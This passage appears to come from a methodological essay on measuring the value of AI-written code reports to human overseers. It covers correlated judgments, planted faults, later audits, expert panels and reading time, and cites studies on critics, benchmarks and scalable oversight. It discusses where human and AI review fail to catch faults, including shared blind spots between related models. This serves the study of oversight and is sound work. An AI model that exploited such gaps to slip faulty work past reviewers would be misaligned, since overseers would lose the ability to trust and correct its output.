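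These figures assume independent cases, but one overseer's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each overseer judges 21 changes and the losses from those judgments have a correlation of only 0.05, the number of cases needed doubles from 210 to 420. Many published comparisons use fewer. Xu and colleagues tested assisted people on 122 items. The people were right 38.3% of the time and the AI alone 37.7%, a difference of less than one item.

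### Planted faults, later audits and expert panels

All these estimates require knowing which changes were faulty, and the most direct way to know is to plant the faults. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each one as if they had found it in review, and checked that an AI critic did not easily catch it. Because of this last step, the critic scores worse than it would on ordinary bugs.

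Other choices make overseers look better. Dong and colleagues replaced 34 of their AI's scores with false ones, then kept only the 26 that a viewer could check from the video, which excluded planted errors that required outside knowledge. The experts caught 44% of the 26. But when they had earlier scored the videos alone, all 12 had accepted a real error, in which a video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of the cell cycle. One commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

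Pădurean and colleagues planted small bugs in working code that an AI had written for 917 students. The students' next attempt succeeded 90% of the time after a planted bug, but only 51% of the time after a natural AI failure. They warn against reading this as a difference in difficulty, since the planted bugs appeared only when a student's prompt had already produced working code. Still, an estimate of how well students repair AI errors based only on the planted bugs would have been far too high.

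For AI reviewers too, the choice of faults can largely determine the result. In the experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught every textbook bug, such as a loop that stops one step early. When the bugs broke conventions of fields such as insurance or aviation, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. In the worked case, with false alarms at 10%, a report that caught every fault would be worth 0.72, and one that caught fewer than 64% would be worth nothing.

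Planting a fault also complicates the report. If someone alters the code after the AI has written about it, the report describes different code, so the experiment can show how overseers react to a wrong report but not how often the AI is wrong. If the AI reports on the altered code, it is judging somebody else's mistake, which it may notice more easily than its own. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes planting known defects in realistic changes and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the code's author, a related model or an independent one. This would help show how much shared blind spots matter.

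Later audits use the faults that come to light. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* examines whether the developer who made a change had to submit a bug fix soon afterwards. In this 2026 study, AI-labelled changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely than other changes to be followed by a fix within a week. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to be followed by a new feature, which suggests that the developers who made them were busier. Without this comparison, the extra fixes would have looked like evidence of worse code.

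Audits of this kind miss faults that nobody has noticed yet. If an audit found only half of the faults that Report A lets through, the report's estimated value would be 0.63 instead of 0.52. These audits also can't show whether rejected changes were faulty, because nobody uses those changes. Someone has to investigate a sample of them separately to estimate how many of the AI's flags were false alarms.

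Automatic tests are quicker but can err in both directions. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests. The changes came from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes how tests written for one solution can fail other correct ones.

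Expert panels can judge faults that tests overlook, but AI may influence the experts. Dong and colleagues' reference scores came from one researcher who had read the AI's comments. Measured against those scores, the AI's help reduced the experts' average error by 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Measured against four references based only on the experts' unaided scores, it reduced the error by between 0.05 and 0.10 points. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of research papers. One scientist reported using Claude Code to check a criticism, and another thought the AI was right but had not read all the code.

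Even a good panel may be too inaccurate for rare faults. Jain and colleagues took the majority verdict of three trained raters as the truth. If each member of such a panel is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases, which is more than the 2% of changes in which Report A misses a fault. In the worked case, these mistakes would make about 20 sound changes in a thousand look like missed faults, and lower the estimated value of Report A from 0.52 to 0.30.

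Sometimes no expert can name the right answer, but several can rule out wrong ones. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) derives an unbiased estimate of an AI's performance from such partial labels. This could help when the question is which of sixteen modules has a bug, but not when the question is whether a change is faulty, since ruling out one of two answers is the same as naming the other.

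### The time spent reading

An overseer should subtract the effort of reading from the report's value:

net value = value of the report − extra minutes per change × loss per minute

Raters in Jain and colleagues' main experiments completed about 14 ratings an hour, or one every 4.2 minutes. Suppose Report A takes that long to read. If one unit of loss is an hour of an engineer's time, reading the report takes time worth 0.07 units per change, and the net value is 0.45. If one unit is five minutes, reading takes time worth 0.84 units, which is more than perfect information could save. The net value is zero when a unit is about eight minutes.

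The 4.2 minutes include the raters' own research, so they probably overstate the time needed to read the AI's output. A report that replaces a long search may even save time. Unaided raters in an earlier round completed 25 ratings an hour, but they rated the full range of sentences, while the later groups rated only those on which the AI was less confident. The simplest solution is to time aided and unaided raters in the same randomised experiment.

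Reading times from an experiment may not match those at work. In the survey behind *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by time spent. Understanding a change from its description had an average rank of 2.98 for changes written by people and 4.01 for those written by AI, so it took up a smaller part of the review for AI changes. Overseers who skim will spend less time reading than participants who read every line, but they may also get less from the report.

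Time matters most when changes arrive faster than people can review them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) states that the volume of AI-produced code quickly exceeds what people can thoroughly check. An overseer with a backlog should compare reports by savings per minute. Report A takes 4.2 minutes per change, so an hour covers 14 changes and saves about 7.4. If a shorter report saved only 0.35 per change but took one minute to read, the same hour would cover 60 changes and save 21.
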